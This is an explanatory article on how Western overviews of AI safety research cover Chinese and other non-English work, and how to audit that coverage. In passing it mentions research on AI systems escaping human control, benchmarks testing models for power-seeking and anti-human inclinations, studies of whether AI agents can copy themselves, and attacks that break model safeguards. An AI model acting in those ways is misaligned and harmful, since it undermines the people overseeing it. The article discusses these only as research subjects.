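# Chinese and non-English AI safety research in Western field overviews

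## What counts as Chinese or non-English AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Researchers disagree about its scope. Some reserve the term for work on catastrophic risks from very capable future systems, such as a system escaping human control, while others apply it to any work that makes a machine-learning system more dependable. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) defended the wider use after sorting 383 papers by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent would let people correct it. Several reports on China cover only frontier AI safety, meaning safety work on the most capable general-purpose models.

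Most surveys and reviews of AI safety are in English, draw on English sources and come from North America and Europe. They may leave out papers by researchers in China, papers written in Chinese, or both. These omissions can differ because many researchers in China publish in English. The same distinction applies to work from Japan, Korea or France.

### Four kinds of field overview

A field overview is any document presented as a description of AI safety research as a whole. There are four main kinds, each with a different process for including works.

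A hand-compiled review lists the work that a small team judges relevant after reading widely. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in an annual series, is a structured list of about 800 links. According to its *Methodology*, the team drew on four sources: every paper on the preprint repository arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract; all papers by about 120 safety researchers; posts from two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum; and several people's personal link lists. The team covered only "technical AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety" and excluded policy, misuse, legislation and standards. It also warned readers not to treat a paper's absence as strong evidence of irrelevance.

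A systematic review replaces much of that judgement with a fixed search and written criteria. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed literature, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 after screening.

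Publication counts cover far more papers because software, rather than a person, classifies the articles by topic. Analysts then count them by year, country or institution, as Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) does in *AI safety*.

The fourth kind is the expert consensus report, in which a panel of scientists agrees on an account of the evidence. The best-known example is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that two prominent scientists from China, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers. Their names show who had a voice in the report, but a reader has to check the references to learn how much research from China it cites.

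### Three bodies of work

The research that an overview might miss falls into three bodies, and a compiler has to look for each in a different place.

English-language papers by researchers at Chinese institutions are the easiest to find. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, produced SALAD-Bench, a set of questions that tests whether a language model will generate toxic content, manipulate people or help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also produced Flames, a benchmark for how well models follow human values. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of state-linked Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, lists both benchmarks. The SALAD-Bench and Flames papers are on arXiv, which is one of the sources searched for the Shallow Review. Flames tests models in Chinese, but its paper is in English, so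 it belongs in this group.

Chinese-language journal papers and theses make up the second body of work. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is about how to control artificial general intelligence. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and has briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote it. The paper traces the danger to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable autonomous consciousness. Sheehan quotes its warning that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The journal's website has the Chinese text with an English title and abstract.

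Other papers come from outside computer science. Yao and Zhang (2024), from a development institute and a school of international relations at Fudan University, discuss existential risk from AI in *人工智能生存性风险*. Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses the Chernobyl accident as a metaphor for an AI disaster in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* and proposes safety thresholds and worst-case planning. A technical review might leave out both papers because of their subject, regardless of their language.

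The usual place to search for this literature is CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the main commercial database of Chinese-language journals and theses. A compiler needs Chinese search terms, starting with 人工智能安全, the standard phrase for "AI safety". The same phrase also means "AI security", so the compiler has to check which meaning applies in each result. Some journals, including the one that published Liu and colleagues, also post articles on their own sites.

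The third body is the reports, standards and evaluations that state-linked institutes produce in Chinese. One example is a 2024 technical document from TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body, that sets requirements for generative AI services. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provides an English version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The drafting organisations included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Such texts rarely appear in journals. TC260 posts documents on its website and on the social media platform WeChat, where the original of SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) appeared. Readers who don't know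 Chinese depend on translators and on specialist digests such as Concordia AI's reports.

Some works fit more than one of these categories. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper from Wuhan University, appeared on arXiv with the Chinese text first and a complete English version after it. Zhao added the English partly for arXiv's moderators and indexing. A compiler who searched arXiv in English could find the paper, although its main text is in Chinese and addresses Chinese engineers.

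### What anquan covers

Zhao discusses the word anquan (安全), which causes much of the trouble because it translates both "safety" and "security". In engineering, safety is about whether a system will damage its surroundings, and security is about whether threats in the surroundings will damage the system. The distinction is clear enough in English that the British government could signal a new mission in 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In Chinese, the distinction depends on context. Zhao's most telling example is "security-informed safety", an established engineering approach, which translates into Chinese as something like "anquan-informed anquan".

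Zhao wants Chinese authors to use another word, anbao (安保), for security. He concedes that laws, national standards and textbooks have already established the old usage, and he does not ask anyone to rename them, so compilers will keep encountering the ambiguous word.

Official usage stretches it further. Sheehan points out that anquan can refer to extreme risks from advanced AI, to the cybersecurity of models, or to "content security", the control of politically sensitive material. A Chinese document on "AI safety" may consequently have any of several subjects:

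- **Content control.** Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), describes standards that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. The standards list 31 risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values".
- **Cybersecurity.** An earlier white paper from CAICT, a think tank within China's industry ministry, groups the risks of AI under cybersecurity, data, algorithms and information security, as DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* shows.
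- **Reliability.** CAICT also runs an AI Safety Benchmark. Its update of May 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods, according to Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.
- **Loss of control.** Liu and colleagues wrote about this risk in 2021, and CAICT's first benchmark in 2024 tested models for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity".

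A single document can mix several of these. The CAICT report that Ding translated covers attacks that break a model's safeguards, floods of low-quality AI content on a news platform, and "value alignment lapses". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the "safety and values" category of FlagEval, an evaluation platform from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, includes one test on help with cyberattacks and another on slander of the Communist Party.

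Analysts disagree about where official usage is heading. A Communist Party decision of July 2024 called for oversight of AI safety. Sheehan concluded that the clause concerned large-scale threats to the public, not AI-generated content, because it appeared near passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Colville doubts that Chinese and Western views are converging. He notes that ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the standards that put political content first. The two analysts were reading different documents, so both can be right. The safe course for a compiler is to classify each text by the risks it lists and give little weight to the word in its title.

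### How a translated title changes the count

The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues is officially titled "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" in English. "Safety Risks" would have been an equally good translation, and many English-speaking researchers would have expected it given the subject.

The search that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used would miss this paper even if both databases indexed it. The search looks in titles, abstracts and author keywords for papers that concern AI and contain a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The paper is clearly about AI, but its English title, abstract and keywords use "security risk" throughout and contain none of those words. The Shallow Review's three arXiv search terms are absent too. If the databases did index the paper, having "Safety" in the title would be enough for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search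 to catch it. People who follow Chinese AI policy still found the paper, and Sheehan and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* both treat it as important early evidence of concern about extreme risks.

The opposite happened with the TC260 requirements. The Chinese drafters' own English title began "Basic security requirements", but CSET's translators changed "security" to "safety", explaining that the text mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, with less on deliberate abuse or sabotage. That choice is reasonable, but the text also has rules on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. So a document partly about censorship has the word an English-speaking compiler looks for in its title, while a paper about losing control of superhuman AI does not. CSET's title for the finished national standard begins with *Cybersecurity Technology* and continues with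 "Basic Safety Requirements", so a compiler who skips cybersecurity standards would miss it, but a keyword search for "safety" would find it.

### Omission by affiliation and omission by language

An overview can leave out papers from Chinese institutions, whatever language they are in (omission by affiliation), or leave out texts because they are in Chinese, wherever their authors work (omission by language).

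Affiliation means the author's employer, not their nationality. The count in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers AI papers in general and assigns authors to the country of the institution where they worked at the time of publication. A Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore adds to the American total, and a paper with authors in both China and the United States counts once for each country.

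Language rules are separate and vary in strictness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in language model evaluation, admits only English-language works as primary records. This rule excludes the Liu paper but leaves SALAD-Bench eligible, although both come from institutions in China. Our World in Data's data cover any article with an English title or abstract, so the Liu paper could qualify despite its Chinese text. According to *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO applies the same condition when it compares countries' AI safety research.

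Sometimes a review filters out non-English papers without a written rule. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh exclude a paper if it does not focus on AI, shows no clear motivation to make AI safe, or is too specific to one application. None of these criteria concerns language, but their search terms are all English, so a paper without an English title, abstract or keywords had almost no chance of being assessed against them.

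An overview's coverage of researchers at Chinese institutions has to be judged separately from its coverage of research written in Chinese. Suppose an overview has 200 references, all in English, and 30 of them have an author at a Chinese institution. Those 30 are good evidence that the compilers did not ignore researchers in China, but they don't show how much relevant work exists in Chinese, which might be ten papers or a thousand. A list with no Chinese-language papers also doesn't show that its compilers overlooked Chinese institutions, because it may include all the English papers from those institutions.

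An overview can also cite many Chinese-language sources and still leave out much of the country's safety research. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* drew on Mandarin searches and government documents and cited WeChat posts, but it focused on institutions with government ties. It left out most university and company research groups, so it misses much of the work they publish, including papers in English.

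## How to check an overview's coverage

Anyone with an overview's methods and reference list can check how well it covers Chinese and other non-English work in five steps. The auditor reads the inclusion rule, lists the sources the compilers searched, calculates what share of the references are Chinese, tests the overview against an independent list of papers, and then runs the same test on similar papers from other countries. This order helps because that share is hard to interpret until the auditor knows what the compilers set out to include.

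### Read the inclusion rule

An inclusion rule usually covers subject, dates and type of publication, and sometimes language. A stated language rule, like the one in *EvalSafetyGap*, makes an overview easy to audit because it explains why Chinese-language papers are missing. None of the five teams discussed below states a language rule in describing its methods.

Arb Research limited the 2025 edition of its Shallow Review to technical work from the year to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions, and left out security entirely. The security exclusion is hard to apply to Chinese papers because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

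In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their method misses some material, including papers published after the search date, most preprints and discussion on online forums. They don't mention language or country among these limitations.

The omission goes back at least to 2020, when Juric, Sandic and Brcic published *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, an early attempt to describe the field by counting publications. They searched for papers in 11 areas, including AI ethics, interpretability and value alignment. Their methods section has no rule for including or excluding papers by language. They warn in their conclusion that the search queries may have inflated or reduced the counts and that some research never reaches peer-reviewed outlets, but they don't discuss language there.

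The other two overviews are expert reports. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI and uses evidence published before December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda that scientists and officials discussed at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It covers technical research but not policy research, so papers on AI governance are ineligible whatever their language.

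| Overview | Where the material came from | Size or period | Language rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arb Research | arXiv, Alignment Forum, LessWrong, Twitter, conference pages, papers by about 120 researchers | About 700 of more than 2,000 links, or about 800 of more than 3,000 | None in the methods |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Web of Science, Scopus, citations from 11 papers | 383 of 2,783 records | None in the methods; English search terms |
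| Juric, Sandic and Brcic | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar | Papers from 1985 to 2019 | None in the methods section |
| Bengio and colleagues | No databases or search terms in the introduction | Evidence published before December 2025 | None in the introduction |
| Casper and Mindermann | The International AI Safety Report, other research agendas, participants' feedback | More than 100 participants from 13 countries | None in the account of the drafting |

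### List the sources searched

An overview that doesn't restrict language may still have had no practical way of finding Chinese texts. For each source the compilers used, the auditor checks whether it could have led them to Chinese-language papers or to English papers from Chinese institutions. For instance, a survey built from the proceedings of the large machine-learning conferences includes only English papers, because those conferences publish in English. Many researchers in China publish there too, so such a survey can cover Chinese institutions well and still contain nothing in Chinese.

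In the Shallow Review, the list of about 120 researchers deserves the closest look, because their papers entered the pool automatically. Everyone else's work had to match a search term, appear on a forum or conference page, or be noticed by a team member. An auditor should check how many of the 120 work at Chinese institutions.

Arb Research gives two different accounts of the size of the review's original pool. One says the team scraped more than 2,000 links and included about 700, and the other says it scraped more than 3,000 and included about 800. The first account implies that at most 35% of links were included, while 800 of the 3,300 candidates in the published data is about 24%. Both percentages are rough because the team also added many links by hand. For an audit, it is best to count the entries in the data file and ignore the summaries.

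That file is unusually helpful because it includes the candidates that the team rejected. A language model first filtered the links for relevance and assigned them to topics. The team then went through the filtered links manually because the automated steps had "systematic omissions". An auditor can use the file to see whether a missing Chinese paper was never a candidate or was removed later.

An outsider can repeat the search behind a systematic review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh print their full query, which they last ran on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain terms for AI and safety, plus a word for some stage of an AI system's life, such as "design", "train" or "operate". Both databases they searched let users filter results by language and by the authors' country. An auditor can rerun the query, count the Chinese-affiliated records before screening, and compare that count with the number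 among the 383 papers that remained afterward. About 14% of all records passed screening, so a much lower rate for Chinese-affiliated papers would need an explanation.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic adjusted their Scopus queries until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. They call this property purity, though information specialists call it precision. It doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed, so a query could be 90% precise and miss every Chinese-language paper. Tuning queries for precision can even reduce coverage. The three researchers dropped some areas, such as verifiability, because they couldn't find queries that gave clean results.

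This step yields little for the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues describe in detail who wrote and reviewed the text, but the introduction doesn't explain how the writers looked for evidence, so the auditor has to go straight to the references. The Singapore Consensus has some of the same uncertainty, because Casper and Mindermann started from the International AI Safety Report and other recent research agendas. Chinese work missing from those documents would also be missing from the first draft, and would get into the Consensus only if a participant or writer added it.

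### Count the coverage share

Coverage share is the fraction of an overview's references that are Chinese-affiliated or that are in a language other than English. The auditor should calculate the two versions separately:

**Coverage share by affiliation** = Chinese-affiliated references ÷ all references

**Coverage share by language** = references in a language other than English ÷ all references

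If the question is about Chinese alone, the second formula counts only Chinese-language references. The arithmetic is simple, but the auditor has to make several decisions first.

The right denominator for a coverage share of *AI Safety for Everyone* is its sample of 383 papers, not its reference list. The reference list includes general works on aviation safety and philosophy, and the safety papers it cites as examples are often there because they are heavily cited. Counting those references would mostly show which papers are famous. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded author affiliations for every paper in the sample, so the data for a coverage share exist, but they didn't break their findings down by country.

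The auditor also needs a threshold for how many of a paper's authors must be at institutions in China. Under the definition used here, one is enough. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter test to mark company research, putting an asterisk beside a reference if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. Applied to China, a majority test would drop many international collaborations and give a lower share. Their asterisks also show that labelling a long reference list by affiliation is practical, though they didn't label theirs by country.

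Affiliations have to come from the papers themselves, because most reference lists give only names and titles, and an author's name doesn't show where they work.

The first 114 references in the *International AI Safety Report* show how much these choices matter. At least eight (7%) come from AI developers in China: technical reports on GLM-4.5, Hunyuan-Large, Kimi K2, Qwen3, Qwen-Image, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and a ByteDance page on Doubao 1.5-pro. This is the author's own count, based on the developers behind the cited models. It did not include a check of university authors' affiliations, so papers from Chinese universities would probably raise the share. Only the ByteDance page appears to be in Chinese, judging by its web address, so the share by language is just under 1%.

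Neither number is an estimate for the whole report, because the references are in order of citation and the first 114 come from the start of a chapter that explains what general-purpose AI is, well before the chapters on risks and safeguards. The eight references also describe AI models and are not primarily safety research. A reader who saw only the 7% might conclude that the writers had consulted Chinese safety research, when all eight could be cited only to identify well-known models. An auditor should therefore note the subject of each reference as well as its origin.

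Counting is still necessary when an overview has a heading for China. The Shallow Review has a "China" entry in its part on large AI companies, which discusses seven developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Baidu, Z, MiniMax and ByteDance) and mostly covers how good their models are. Arb Research judges that Chinese companies often don't attempt to make their models safe, and that they release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as soon as training ends. The entry's only sentence on academic research is that the Chinese safety scene is growing. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta list 13, 14, 21 and 6 outputs respectively, but the China entry has no such list.

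Still, Chinese researchers appear in other parts of the review. The entry on whether AI agents can copy themselves names Xudong Pan, whom Casper and Mindermann list as a contributor from Fudan University. Another entry refers readers to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Nobody seems to have published a fair coverage share, which would have to count all of the roughly 800 links.

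There also seems to be no published coverage share for AI safety overviews in general, and none of the five teams reports one in its methods. Claims that overviews contain "almost no" Chinese research, or "plenty" of it, therefore rest on impressions or small counts.

### Measure recall

A coverage share has a basic weakness, which is that the auditor can't tell whether it is too low without knowing how much eligible Chinese work exists. If 15% of an overview's references are Chinese-affiliated, that could be generous or stingy. Recall deals with this by starting from the papers that the overview could have included:

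**Recall** = eligible papers on an independent list that the overview includes ÷ all eligible papers on that list

The list must be independent of the overview. A list built from the overview's references will give a recall of 100%, and one built from the arXiv search its compilers used will mostly repeat their omissions. Concordia AI's database of Chinese safety papers is a possible starting point for English-language work by Chinese institutions, and a CNKI search is one for Chinese-language work.

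Next, the auditor removes papers that fall outside the overview's subject or dates. It would be unfair to mark down the Shallow Review for omitting a 2021 paper or a national standard. But the auditor should keep papers that the overview excludes only because of their language. If the auditor removes every Chinese-language paper because an overview accepts only English ones, the result won't show that the overview omits them. The auditor should calculate recall for those papers and state that the language rule accounts for the zero. Ideally, whoever decides which papers are eligible shouldn't know which ones the overview includes.

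Digital object identifiers and arXiv numbers are more reliable than names and titles for matching the two lists. One Fudan researcher is "Xudong Pan" in the Shallow Review and "Pan Xudong" in the Singapore Consensus, and a paper originally in Chinese may have more than one English title.

The imaginary overview from the previous section has 200 references, all in English, and 30 of them are Chinese-affiliated. Its coverage share is 15% by affiliation (30 ÷ 200) and 0% by language (0 ÷ 200). Suppose an auditor has also compiled three independent lists of eligible papers.

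| Invented list | Eligible papers | In the overview | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English papers, Chinese-affiliated | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| English papers, no author in China | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Chinese-language papers from institutions in China | 40 | 0 | 0% |

The overview includes 20 of the 80 English papers from Chinese institutions on the auditor's list, a recall of 25%. Its other 10 Chinese-affiliated references aren't on the list, so the list is incomplete too. If the list is a fair sample, the overview's 30 references are about a quarter of what exists, and the total is about 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120 papers.

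That assumption is often too optimistic. Well-known papers tend to be on everyone's lists, so any two lists overlap more than they would by chance. This makes recall look better than it is and the estimated total too small. The overview includes no Chinese-language papers, so its references can't be used to estimate whether there are 40 or 4,000 of them.

### Compare with similar papers

Every selective overview leaves out most of the literature, so a recall of 25% doesn't necessarily mean poor coverage. The Shallow Review was meant to be a usable guide to the field, which partly explains its low recall. To find out whether it covers Chinese work less well than other work, the auditor needs to calculate recall in the same way for a second list of similar papers without a Chinese-affiliated author.

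In the invented example, the overview included 25% of English papers with an author in China and 45% of similar papers from elsewhere, so the papers from China were a little over half as likely to be included. If the overview's other 170 references are 45% of the eligible papers from the rest of the world, there are about 378 such papers. Adding the 120 from China gives about 498 eligible English papers, of which 24% have an author in China, compared with 15% of the overview's references.

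The three lists also separate the two kinds of omission. Comparing recall for English papers with and without an author in China (25% and 45%) tests for omission by affiliation. Comparing recall for Chinese-language papers and English papers from Chinese institutions (0% and 25%) tests for omission by language. An auditor who pooled all 120 papers from China would get a recall of 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%, and couldn't tell which kind of omission was responsible.

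The Chinese list and the comparison list should at least match in topics, years and types of publication. Otherwise a gap in recall may only reflect the compilers' interests. For example, if the Chinese list were mostly papers on adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and the comparison list were mostly interpretability papers, an overview that concentrates on interpretability would have lower recall for China even if its compilers paid no attention to where authors worked.

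Deciding whether to match papers by citation count is harder. Compilers have good reason to prefer influential papers, which favors matching. But if researchers in Europe and North America cite Chinese work less because they haven't come across it, citation counts already contain part of the bias the auditor wants to measure, and matching would hide that part. It is therefore sensible to report the comparison both with and without matching.

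A coverage gap measured on short lists is unreliable. With 80 papers on each list, a standard 95% confidence interval for the hypothetical 20-point gap runs from about 6 to 34 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 20 papers on each list and the same percentages (5 papers from China included and 9 from elsewhere), the interval runs from 49 points in favour of papers from elsewhere to 9 points in favour of papers from China, so the audit couldn't establish which group was covered better.

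Where the compilers have published their rejected candidates, as Arb Research did, the auditor can go further and split recall into two parts:

**Recall** = share of listed papers that reached the candidate pool × share of those that the compilers kept

Suppose that 50 of the 80 Chinese-affiliated papers reached the pool and the compilers kept 20 of them. The overview then covers 25% of the group (62.5% reached the pool × 40% of those kept). Of the 80 papers from elsewhere, suppose 54 reached the pool and 36 were kept, which gives 45% (67.5% × 66.7%). These figures are also invented. The search found almost equal shares of the two groups, so most of the gap arose when the compilers chose what to keep. Adding more databases would do little to close it, and the compilers would need to re-examine how they judged relevance. Papers they added by hand never passed through the pool, so those need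 a separate tally.

### Chinese experts on a panel

Having contributors from China does not show that an overview covers research from China. The *International AI Safety Report* has several such contributors. China is among the countries that nominated members of its Expert Advisory Panel, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are again senior advisers. But Bengio and colleagues explain that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the writing team had full discretion over the content. Panel members commented on a consolidated draft, and the writers took up those comments where they thought it appropriate.

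Reviewers can comment on a draft without searching the literature. A reviewer may correct a claim about Chinese regulation or suggest a missing paper without opening a Chinese database, and the writers can decline the suggestion. Experts from China also don't necessarily recommend work in Chinese, since they will naturally suggest papers that an international team can read.

The writers' affiliations are somewhat more informative, since writers choose the references. One of the report's 33 named writers, Kwan Yee Ng, works at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety in China, and none of the others lists a Chinese institution. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft include LG AI Research and Naver from South Korea but none from mainland China. This evidence is still indirect, because a single writer who reads Chinese could have added a great deal of Chinese research or worked on a chapter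 where it hardly came up.

Researchers from China had a larger part in the Singapore Consensus. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute or Concordia AI. One of the three lead writers is also from Concordia AI, and the contributors include staff of CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and Ant Group. According to Casper and Mindermann, participants gave feedback in writing and in person over several rounds. With so many informed readers, the Singapore Consensus is less likely to have omitted a major line of Chinese research than a report by a small team in one country. Participants could have pointed to Chinese-language work, but the account of the drafting doesn't say whether anyone did, and it doesn't mention a search in Chinese. The agenda's call for benchmarks in many languages is about testing AI systems, not covering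 the literature.

To show that the compilers used Chinese-language research, an auditor needs Chinese-language works in the references, a record of searches with Chinese terms, or a statement that a particular person was assigned to read that literature. For the Consensus, an auditor can start with the reference lists of the main report and the companion report on AI agents. It helps to count the two lists separately because the companion report covers rules for agents in several jurisdictions, including China, and may therefore cite Chinese policy documents. In a combined count, a high share of Chinese sources in the companion report could hide a low share in the main research agenda.

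## Where Chinese and other non-English work drops out

Before a paper can appear in a field overview, a compiler has to find it, open it, read it and decide that it belongs. If no search returns the paper, the compiler never gets to judge it. This section follows two papers from earlier sections. Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper on controlling artificial general intelligence is in Chinese with an English abstract, so a compiler could miss or reject it at almost any step. The SALAD-Bench paper on testing language models is in English and on arXiv, so if an overview leaves it out, language is probably not the cause.

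### Where authors publish

Whether a paper reaches a Western overview depends first on where its authors submit it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues cite figures in *Beyond openness* (2025) showing that Chinese-language natural science journals published about 997,300 citable articles in 2023. Researchers in China published about 728,700 that year in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, a part of Web of Science that is nearly all in English. These totals probably overstate how much AI research is published in Chinese, because the field's leading conferences publish in English.

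For years, many Chinese universities pushed researchers towards English by giving cash bonuses and promotions for papers in journals covered by the Science Citation Index. In February 2020, the education and science ministries told institutions to stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they published. The science ministry also asked researchers under evaluation to submit a few representative papers, with at least a third, in principle, from Chinese journals.

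The effect on AI safety papers is hard to predict. A Chinese journal can publish in English, so a paper may satisfy the rule without being in Chinese. The ministry also continued to count papers at top international conferences as high-quality work, so machine-learning researchers still have good reason to write in English. The rule probably matters more for scholars of law, politics and international relations, who already publish more in Chinese.

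### What the databases contain

A systematic review can only find papers that its databases index. In *Web of Science and Scopus language coverage*, Vera-Baceta, Thelwall and Kousha counted all the documents the two databases held for 2018. English made up 92.6% of those in Scopus and 95.4% of those in Web of Science. The table gives their counts for English and five other languages, with a separate count for technology, the category that includes computer science.

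| Language | Scopus, all | Web of Science, all | Scopus, technology | Web of Science, technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,918,452 | 2,807,442 | 1,645,358 | 1,128,087 |
| Chinese | 86,821 | 7,231 | 68,362 | 3,047 |
| Japanese | 8,998 | 1,397 | 4,123 | 429 |
| Korean | 3,362 | 1,999 | 2,440 | 1,081 |
| French | 22,014 | 17,202 | 1,331 | 155 |
| Spanish | 30,632 | 37,113 | 3,887 | 2,434 |

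Scopus had 12 times as many Chinese-language documents as Web of Science, so a review that searches both, like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's, depends almost entirely on Scopus for Chinese-language work. Even the Scopus total is less than a tenth of the number of Chinese-language science articles published in 2023, although the comparison is rough because the figures cover different years. Scopus held only 1,487 Chinese-language documents in the social sciences, so a paper like the one from Fudan University on existential risk was much less likely to be included than a technical one.

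OpenAlex, a free database that a non-profit launched in 2022, has a larger share of non-English papers than Web of Science. In *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAlex labels 75% of its papers as English, compared with more than 96% in English in Web of Science. Papers in Japanese are 31 times as common in OpenAlex as in Web of Science, and papers in Korean are 60 times as common.

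OpenAlex still covers Chinese journals poorly. Zhang and colleagues searched it for the 1,987 journals on a Peking University Library list of core Chinese-language journals and found 734, or 37%. For those 734, OpenAlex had 24% as many articles as Wanfang Data, a large Chinese database they used as the benchmark. If the missing journals publish about as many articles each as the ones found, OpenAlex has roughly 9% of all the articles in core Chinese journals (37% × 24%).

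OpenAlex's coverage also varies by subject. It includes 70% of the core journals in biology, 34% in industrial technology (where Chinese libraries classify computing) and 15% in politics and law.

Coverage of AI safety is probably worse than these averages suggest, because most of the research is recent and OpenAlex has the fewest gaps for 2000 to 2015. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 94% of OpenAlex's Chinese journal articles came from its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph, which has since closed. Much of that material originally came from CNKI. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) examines papers from China that OpenAlex labels as English. CNKI supplied 60–70% of them for 2003 to 2011, but almost none by 2016. The team suspects that CNKI's limits on overseas users stopped automated collection, but it had no access to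 either company's systems and calls its evidence circumstantial.

Even when OpenAlex includes a paper, its record is often incomplete. Only 7% of the Chinese journal articles that Zhang and colleagues examined had any references attached, so a reviewer following citations would reach few of them. Only 44% had a linked institution, and an analyst counting papers by country would miss most of the rest, so poor coverage of Chinese-language journals also lowers the count of Chinese-affiliated papers.

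### Search terms and classifiers

English search terms miss papers that have no English title, abstract or keywords. They can also miss papers with translated abstracts, as happened with Liu and colleagues' paper.

Filtering by language can also miss Chinese papers, because OpenAlex infers a paper's language from its abstract, or from the title if there is no abstract, and many Chinese papers have both in English. Zhang and colleagues studied only journals that publish in Chinese, and found that OpenAlex labelled 92% of the articles as English and 5% as Chinese. Zheng and colleagues opened a sample of CNKI papers labelled as English and found that 99% were in Chinese. An analyst who filtered for Chinese would have missed nearly all of this literature, which would instead have been counted as English research in a search for English papers. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAlex has since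 improved its labels, so the problem mainly affects studies that used older data.

ETO's publication counts use a trained classifier instead of a keyword list. They omit work published only in Chinese, however good the model is. For Chinese papers with English abstracts, the classifier may do better than a keyword search. ETO's definition is broad and includes security, which should help with a paper like Liu and colleagues'. It also produces some false positives, and ETO treats its counts as estimates. A classifier trained mostly on abstracts by fluent English writers could also misjudge translated ones, so anyone relying on one should test it on a sample of translated abstracts.

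English searches could reach more Chinese work than they usually do. East View's *Academic Reference* page describes a CNKI product with over 17 million English abstracts from journals, proceedings and theses published in mainland China. But someone compiling an overview has to know about it and have a subscription. An ordinary university library search may miss this work, because CNKI doesn't supply its metadata to Ex Libris, whose software many libraries use for their catalogues. Ex Libris' *CNKI* page says the existing CNKI collections are out of date and that the company will mark them "Not Maintained".

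### Access to CNKI since 2023

CNKI holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly work published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). In March 2023 its operator told institutions abroad that it would suspend part of the service, citing China's rules on cross-border data transfers, the South China Morning Post reported.

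The suspension began on 1 April. It stopped overseas users from downloading the full text of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, librarians' associations said in the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). Users could still search these collections and read the abstracts, according to East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023). Georgetown University, home to both CSET and ETO, was one of CNKI's roughly 1,600 institutional users outside mainland China. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) names it among those that lost access.

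The suspension did not cover journal articles, which matter most for this topic, but some became unavailable for a separate reason. After China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation in 2022, CNKI withdrew some articles to check whether it had copyright permission to distribute them. In April 2024 most journal content was still available, but users could neither search for nor download the withdrawn articles, according to *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the University of California's digital library. This loss is harder to notice than a blocked download because the compiler doesn't learn that the article exists. In their joint statement, the librarians had asked CNKI to stop deleting such records from its indexes.

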